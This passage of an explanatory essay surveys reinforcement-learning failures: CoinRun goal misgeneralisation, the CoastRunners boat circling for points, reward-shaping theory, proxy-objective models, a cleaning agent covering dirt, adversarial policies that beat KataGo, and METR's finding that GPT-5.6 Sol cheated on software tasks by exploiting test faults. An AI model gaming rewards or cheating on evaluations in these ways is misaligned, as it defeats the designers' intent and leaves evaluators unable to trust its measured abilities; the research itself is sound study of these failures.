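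Agents given some of this structure did somewhat better. One type converts the picture into a list of objects with positions and sizes, then chooses moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. Its scores fell by 20% on average, the smallest loss of any type. Changes of colour had little effect on agents that worked from objects, but most of these agents still did badly when the gameplay changed.

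The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers only agents trained on a single Atari game each. But the result does show that sticky actions solved only a small part of the problem. They prevented the agents from replaying memorised sequences, but the agents still relied on details of the original games that people don't need.

### CoinRun: practised levels and new ones

In most of machine learning, researchers test a system on examples they kept out of its training data. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most common reinforcement learning benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing. They wrote that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed completely on the eleventh.

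Researchers at OpenAI wrote CoinRun to measure the problem. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and must run and jump past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed and varies the level's length, height and obstacles, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like.

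Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another on an unlimited supply, of which it played about two million. All the agents had the same amount of practice. The researchers then tested each agent on levels it had never played, and repeated the whole experiment five times with newly generated levels. They used two network designs, the small one from DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent solved.

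| Training levels | Small network, practised levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they had practised but only two thirds of the new ones. A researcher who tested them only on the practised levels, as was usual with Atari, would have missed this gap. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, presumably because memorising each level became harder and general rules about jumping over obstacles became more useful.

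Network design also affected how well the agent did on new levels. After training on the same 4,000 levels for the same length of time, the deeper network solved 96% of new levels and the smaller one 78%. Two network designs can differ in something like the rule that Chollet's lookup table uses for comparisons. Cobbe and colleagues also found that replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones during training on 500 levels improved its results on new levels more than any of the standard techniques for discouraging memorisation.

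How many training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a simple maze game that the researchers also generated, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Narrowing the gap to one percentage point took about 64,000 training mazes.

Chollet regarded CoinRun as an improvement on testing agents on their training data, but thought it measured only local generalisation. The new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, so they are new samples of a known task. Developers also have the generator, so they can get a high score just by producing more training levels. The last row of the table supports this, since the deeper network reached 98% with unlimited levels.

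The method is still in use. For *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), researchers trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested them on 500 new ones, to collect examples for a program that predicts how well an agent will generalise. But however many levels the generator produces, some features, including the coin's position, are the same in all of them.

### The coin that moved

An agent that runs to the right and avoids obstacles will collect the coin in every standard CoinRun level it survives, whether or not it has learned anything about coins. It could score 98% on new levels because they also have the coin at the far right. Scores on the benchmark therefore could not show whether an agent had learned to go to the coin or to the end of the level.

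In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels, where the coin is always next to the wall at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

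An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it quite often because it lies on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication that shares the game's title, the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for an agent to which the coin had no significance. The researchers thought the small difference might come from better avoidance of obstacles, and they observed the first agent running straight past coins.

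This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is still capable but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Cobbe and colleagues' agents mostly showed capability failure on new levels, by dying or getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause outcomes that an incompetent one could not.

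Unlike the reward for the program that paused Tetris, the CoinRun reward was exactly what the designers intended. It was given for collecting the coin, and the agent scored badly on it when researchers moved the coin.

Saying that an agent has a goal summarises its behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make that summary precise. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of a range of possible goals with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule with no goal. In a small grid of squares, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that reliably went to where the target used to be was pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on observing the agents.

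One of those observations shows how hard it is to identify the goal. Langosco and colleagues used a training method that pairs a policy, which chooses moves, with a "critic", which guides the policy's training by estimating how much reward is likely to follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers made this wall permeable. If the policy had also been aiming for the wall, the character should have stopped there, but it ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, although the reward was for neither.

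The agent arguably made no mistake. During training, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, and the agent had no way to tell which one the designers meant. This ambiguity is the problem for the designers because, as with the stars and moons, the result depends on which solution is easiest to find with the training method.

That preference can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted, although a designer might just as well have cared about the shape.

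The substitute goal can also be something that was useful in training. In one game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

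### What varied training cures

Training on more levels of the same kind would not have taught the agent to seek the coin. The agent in the 2023 replication had trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was at the end of every one, so the agent could succeed by heading for the end. Adding more of these levels would be like adding more photos of cows on grass in Geirhos and colleagues' example, which would not teach an image classifier to recognise a cow without the grass.

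Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and that more variation helped further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never encountered one.

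Other shortcuts were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer always worked, but the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically how this can happen. Suppose that scores in each maze run from 0 to 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average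 score is within some small ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the agent that ignores the cheese.

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, for example, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.01 of reward on average. If the agent later works in mazes where the cheese is nearly always elsewhere, it may lose almost all of its reward. The proof shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels changed the result considerably, because the outcome also depends on which solution the training method tends to find.

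Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to reduce its regret rather than to raise its average score. Its regret in a maze is the best score anyone could get there minus the score the agent gets. A second program searches for mazes in which the agent's regret is high and gives it those to practise on. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it soon meets many such mazes, even if they were rare at first. The ideal result is the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, known as the minimax regret policy. They prove that a policy within ε of that ideal will also be within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available mazes.

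Real training only approximates the ideal. In the experiments with small generated grid worlds, standard training on a fixed mixture produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based training was more robust, especially in its more advanced forms, but it sometimes failed too.

Researchers still know little about how to predict these failures. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how an agent's training affects what it does in unfamiliar environments. The study used more than 100 training procedures and tested each resulting agent in over 250 such environments. It focused particularly on agents trained in several stages, each with its own goal, because earlier work had hardly examined how the order of the stages affects which goal the agent ends up pursuing.

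The CoinRun failure fits Chollet's account of shortcuts, but researchers could easily fix it once they knew that the coin's position mattered. By the standard set out earlier, it is evidence of narrow training data more than of a limit on what a fixed objective can produce. The Atari results are more troubling for defenders of these methods, because agents that had coped with sticky actions failed when researchers changed other things.

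Regret-based training partly automates the search for the relevant variation. It still depends on the designers' software being able to generate the revealing situations, and on the reward being correct when they occur. If the generator can't move the coin, the search will never find a level with the coin in the middle. The method can find rare cases among the situations the designers have made possible, which are Chollet's known unknowns, but it offers no protection against a change that nobody built into the generator, let alone a wholly new game.

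## A boat race: what happens to whatever the reward leaves out

The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal after researchers moved the coin, although the reward was correct. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward itself was faulty, so an agent behaved in an unintended way even in the game it had trained on.

### The CoastRunners experiment

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they used it as the reward and added the game to an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on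 racing games.

The trained agent did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared a while after being hit, and it steered in a large circle timed so that it hit each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

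The agent outscored people, but they were presumably trying to win the race. A person who cared only about points might have circled too. Yet anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

### Why circling was the best policy

The agent had no reason to finish, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each and takes 100 seconds to complete, so finishing earns 200 points. Suppose also that the lagoon is 10 seconds from the start, and that each circle there takes 6 seconds and hits three targets. In the remaining 90 seconds, the boat completes 15 circles and earns 450 points.

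An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. In this example, a bonus of more than 250 points would be enough if the game stops after 100 seconds. If the game runs for 1,000 seconds, circling earns 4,950 points and the bonus has to exceed 4,750. With no time limit, no fixed bonus is large enough.

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, which keeps the value of endless circling finite but also reduces the weight of the bonus. If a reward loses 1% of its remaining weight for every second of delay, a bonus 100 seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value.

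The fires and collisions do not appear anywhere in this calculation. Training could discourage them only if they cost the boat some targets.

A small error in the reward can be enough to cause this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an artificial environment in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward, say 1,000 points, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means to the goal. If a faulty reward gives the agent 50 points for each step it spends in that state, it earns more per step by staying there permanently than by going on to the goal.

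### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it may never reach a distant goal and never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

Shaping can produce loops like the boat's. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1 point, so going back and forth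 forever earns more than finishing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) describes their method as an answer to loops like the bicycle's. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

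F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full and the extra reward is just the change in potential. In Klassen's example the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2 points, the same as without shaping.

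The same cancellation happens on any closed loop. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential between the start and the goal is added once and subtracted once, so the total is Φ(goal) − Φ(start) for every route.

When γ is less than 1, the weighted extra rewards over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation and sₙ the last one. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change preserves the best policy in every environment, although others may do so in a particular one.

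In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the boat's circling to reward shaping that breaks this rule. The boat gains points from the targets on every lap and never loses them. But they treat the target points as added to some underlying reward for finishing, whereas OpenAI describes the targets as the source of the game's own score.

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy was best under the original reward. If the original reward was the game's score, circling was already the best policy, and no amount of this shaping would have changed that. To fix this, the designers would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing. They could then have used distance along the course as the potential to speed up learning.

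*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. An agent trained with such rewards can end up repeating a loop that earns reward, but only if such a loop exists and training finds it.

### When the reward covers only part of what people value

Time was the scarce resource in the boat race, since a boat can't circle the lagoon and advance along the course at once. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this situation. The model describes the world as a list of quantities that people value, where more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one quantity means lowering another. A designer gives a robot a proxy objective that counts only some of these quantities, and the robot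 gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. It has four quantities, but two are enough to show the effect. Let x be advertising revenue and y the well-being of the community, and let the total benefit be x + y. Users' limited attention imposes the constraint x² + y² ≤ 100. The proxy counts only revenue. The table starts from an invented point and assumes the system always uses all the available attention.

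| Stage | Revenue (x) | Well-being (y) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early gains | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best total | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Past the best point | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Highest revenue | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy works well, because a small loss of well-being brings a large gain in revenue. After the best point, the loss outweighs the gain, but the system continues because revenue is still rising. The last 0.4 units of revenue reduce well-being by 2.8 units.

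Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every quantity missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these quantities were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

The harm can be limited. In the table, well-being can't fall below zero, and the final total is only modestly worse than the starting one. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any level of benefit, the feasible states that provide at least that much must form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one neglected quantity must be able to fall very far.

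A different invented example meets these conditions. Suppose each unit of revenue people gain lowers their well-being by one unit, and the harm to them starts at 1 and doubles with each unit of well-being lost. The harm is 32 when they have gained 5 units of revenue and 1,024 when they have gained 10. The eventual loss depends on how low well-being can go.

The theorem applies whichever quantities the designer leaves out and however the robot searches. It depends most heavily on the assumption that the robot keeps optimising until the proxy can go no higher, but real systems run out of time or computing power. In the table, stopping anywhere between the start and a revenue of 9.6 would leave people better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power as a safeguard against faulty objectives.

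Another theorem does not assume scarce resources. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* considers all possible policies, including those that choose their moves partly at random. It shows that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, unless the two rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. This is a weak conclusion, since training may never make that change. The result also no longer holds when the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies.

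### What stronger agents did with faulty rewards

A faulty reward may do no harm while an agent is too weak to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what happens as agents become stronger, using simulations of road traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a true reward not used in training. Their main measure of strength was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

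In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars trying to join a highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the faulty one favoured high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting raised the reward. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is about to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 50 km/h. If it waits, the nine travel at 60 km/h and the tenth at zero. The average is then 54 km/h, which is higher even though the passenger in the tenth car never arrives.

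With five of the nine faulty rewards, stronger agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five the drop was sudden, because agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy. Pan and colleagues point out that researchers who extrapolated from smaller agents would have had little warning of these drops. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, another way of making it stronger, also lowered the true reward, while the faulty reward stayed about the same.

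The substitute and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for trained agents, though not in the example of average speed and journey time. A designer could therefore check that a substitute reward usually rises with the true one and still choose a substitute that fails when an agent optimises it hard.

The other four faulty rewards did not cause this harm as the networks grew. One version of Riverraid rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks shot less but also scored more points, because they survived long enough to pass more checkpoints.

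Two of the five harmful cases depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The stronger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk but made treatment more expensive. This counts as a failure only because the researchers took cost to be what a poorer patient cares about. The stronger pandemic agents kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but lost points for the political damage of restricting people before there were clear signs of infection. The traffic results are more convincing. The researchers also designed the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

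Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. They compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. The three detectors they tested did well on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%.

### Penalising side effects

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot does damage by reducing quantities outside the proxy, so one remedy is to stop it from changing them. If everything outside a well-chosen proxy stays constant, any rise in the proxy is a real benefit. But the restriction can leave the robot with nothing to do. In the revenue example, revenue can't rise above its starting value of 2.8 if well-being is held at 9.6.

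In practice, nobody can list every quantity that a robot should leave alone, so some proposals restrict changes to the world as a whole. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a large penalty on the difference between the likely state of the world with the AI system and its likely state without it. This penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust versions of this idea to remain difficult to build.

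They also consider letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, people put in the quantities they would now most like a little more of. In the revenue example, they would switch the proxy to well-being once revenue had passed 7.1. The proof that this helps assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Between reviews, a wasteful robot might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only sure protection is to switch it off immediately.

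A recent experiment tried a narrower penalty, applied only to behaviours the designer had already identified. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained agents to clean a simulated room of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agents were meant to carry the dirt to the bin, but the reward came from a simple sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt, so they were rewarded as much for covering dirt as for removing it.

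Osei first checked the sensor with two hand-written programs on 20 layouts, and the sensor score barely distinguished them. One program only covered dirt, and it always got the maximum score of 24 while delivering nothing. The other carried dirt to the bin, and on average it scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches.

An agent trained on the sensor reward scored 23 and delivered nothing. Osei had added potential-based shaping to help it learn, but as expected from the theorem, this did not correct the fault in the underlying reward. A second agent also received a penalty for covering dirt or for ending an episode while still carrying some. It scored 23 as well, covered no dirt, and delivered two of the four patches.

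The penalty fits this environment unusually well because every patch that disappears from view has gone into the bin, gone under a cover, or stayed with the agent. The rise in the sensor score therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, and a firm limit on those events would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given rise. This holds only because Osei's list of ways for dirt to disappear is complete, so the penalty deals with what Chollet calls known unknowns.

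The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent trained for 800 episodes rather than 500, and half of its training material at each update came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of the agent's memory during training and its performance fell back towards that of the first agent, which suggests that the penalty was not enough by itself. Osei used one fixed layout for both agents and does not claim that the method works on others. Osei writes that the second agent never abandoned dirt it had picked up, but the paper's totals include one penalised event. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended that episode still carrying a patch.

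### Success for the algorithm, failure for the designer

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, including a robot arm that flipped over a block it was supposed to stack. They point out that a researcher developing a learning algorithm can reasonably see an unexpected loophole as a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find a way to a high reward, while someone who wants a stack of blocks can reasonably call the robot useless. On this view, the algorithm did its job and the designer specified the task badly.

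An unexpected solution can also be what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues mention a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised Go experts and was pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol. They write that welcome and unwelcome surprises lie on a spectrum, and that they know of no objective way to separate them.

CoastRunners gave a fair result as a test of learning algorithms, since the agent found a strategy that outscored human players. The mistake was to treat the points as a measure of racing. The objective was carelessly chosen, as it was for the program that paused Tetris, so the result has little bearing on Chollet's claim about well-specified tasks.

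Most of OpenAI's suggested remedies use information from outside the score. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course, or people could rate its attempts. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback from such ratings might have prevented the circling. An agent could also learn from many similar games that races usually have a finish line, which is closer to how a person understands a new game.

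These remedies can fail too. OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat doing so as a minor mistake where the stakes are higher. Krakovna and colleagues add that a reward learned from human feedback may misrepresent what people want, and that an agent can then exploit the error.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small environments, including a miniature boat race. Some of them have both a visible reward for training and a separate performance function that measures what the designer really wants. Two standard agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function. The paper attributes this to the agents having no mechanism for dealing with the difference between the two.

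The choice between the two judgements can greatly change the measured ability of a current system. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR summarises such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

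METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
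|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same set of attempts. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with tasks it did not do as intended. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do those tasks properly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

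METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions.

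## Dota 2 and Go: strong programs beaten by unfamiliar play

The boat-racing agent had a faulty reward. In a competitive game, designers can avoid that problem by rewarding victory, which is what they want. Programs trained to win at Dota 2 and Go beat the best human players, but later lost to weaker opponents who played in unfamiliar ways.

### Learning from copies of oneself

A program learning a game needs opponents about as strong as itself, because it learns little if its games are always one-sided. Self-play provides these opponents by having the program play copies of itself, which improve as it does. AlphaZero learned this way.

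A program wins about half its games against an identical copy, however good or bad it is, so developers also test each new version against older ones. But a version that wins every game against an older one may still be no better against opponents in general. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock loses to a successor that always plays paper. The next version beats paper by always playing scissors, and the one after that beats scissors by returning to rock.

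Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training only approximates them, because it uses a limited number of games and a network that makes errors, and it corrects those errors only in positions that come up. Suppose a network misjudges a type of position that occurs in one practice game in a million. Over 50 million games, the position comes up about 50 times, so correcting the error hardly changes the average result. The practice opponent is a copy with the same weakness, so it will not aim for such positions. But an opponent who can bring one about in every game may win every time.

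### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is an online battle game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and much of the map is hidden from each team.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one neural network to control the five heroes. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Chollet put its total practice at 45,000 years of play. The reward also included points for things like collecting resources. This could have caused the sort of trouble seen in the boat race, but the team found that its original choice of rewards worked fairly well.

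OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with only 17 of the 117 heroes (Chollet counted 16) and without the items that let a player control several units at once. The heroes' purchases followed hand-written rules. Chollet therefore objected that the program had not generalised even to the full game.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that a single match could not show whether the program understood the full variety of challenges people might devise. They let the public play against it for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. Before the public matches began, Irpan (2019) predicted on his blog that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", an unorthodox trick that the program handled badly.

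OpenAI Five won 7,215 of its 7,257 public games, or 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games between them.

Chollet, by contrast, cited the same matches as evidence that the program was "very brittle", because players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably within days. Most of the evidence that they could beat it reliably comes from one team, which won ten games according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). That leaves 32 wins among the other 28 winning teams, so at least 24 of them won only once.

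Most of the winners were also highly skilled. GamesBeat reported that 63% of the people who beat OpenAI Five held the game's top rank, and ONE Esports reported that the first team to beat it was a professional team from Thailand. Chollet's description of the winners as "non-champion" players is accurate, but most people who tried to beat the program failed.

ONE Esports attributed the team's ten-game winning streak to consistent "split-pushing", in which players attack different parts of the map separately instead of gathering for a large fight. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and that early versions fell far behind when opponents avoided them. The team may have exploited the same weakness, but this is only a guess, because the final version was better at avoiding fights itself. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI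 Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event. The program therefore could not change its approach after a few such defeats, as a human team probably would have.

The overall record is good evidence of skill against the strategies people usually tried, but the streak suggests that at least one strategy worked repeatedly. Four days was too short to find out how many other teams could have learned it.

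OpenAI Five also needed help when the game changed. Over ten months, the engineers transferred its network to a revised version of the game or of their own software more than twenty times, then resumed training. One game update came eight days before the match with OG. Transferring the network saved a great deal of work, which suggests that much of the old skill was reusable, but the program still needed further training at enormous scale to adjust. The team later trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. After two months, the new network won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

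### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that their version of KataGo played like a weak professional without search, and that it played better than any human when it used more than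 about 128 visits.

The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn, then trained another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with a much smaller, random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to defeat KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not give the adversary the network's parameters.

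The adversary started as a random network, which would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so it first trained against weak versions saved early in KataGo's training. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it reached the final version, the researchers gradually increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

Their first adversary won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while hopeless stones remained in KataGo's territory. People would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo was set to use computer rules that did not award the territory while they were there. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. This created a small weakness, because in some positions every available move loses stones and passing is correct.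 The change defeated the first adversary completely, so the researchers trained another one.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the ring and wins.

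In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started setting up the ring on move 20 and surrounding it on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. In games like this, its estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

The table shows how often the adversary beat KataGo without the passing restriction. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

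| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points either way. More search clearly helped KataGo, but at ten million visits each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

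The researchers also examined ten positions from games that KataGo, playing at 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. With further training against deeper search, the adversary learned to set traps that took more moves to complete. It beat KataGo at a million visits, and in five positions from those wins, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion. Unlimited search would eventually find the best move in any position, but no practical amount removed the weakness.

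Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power that the researchers estimated had gone into KataGo. The adversary still played Go poorly, ranking at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

KataGo beats professionals but loses to the adversary, which loses to ordinary amateurs. The amateurs' wins make the result informative, because an adversary that beat everybody might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking can describe all three results. KataGo remains far better than the adversary at Go as people usually play it.

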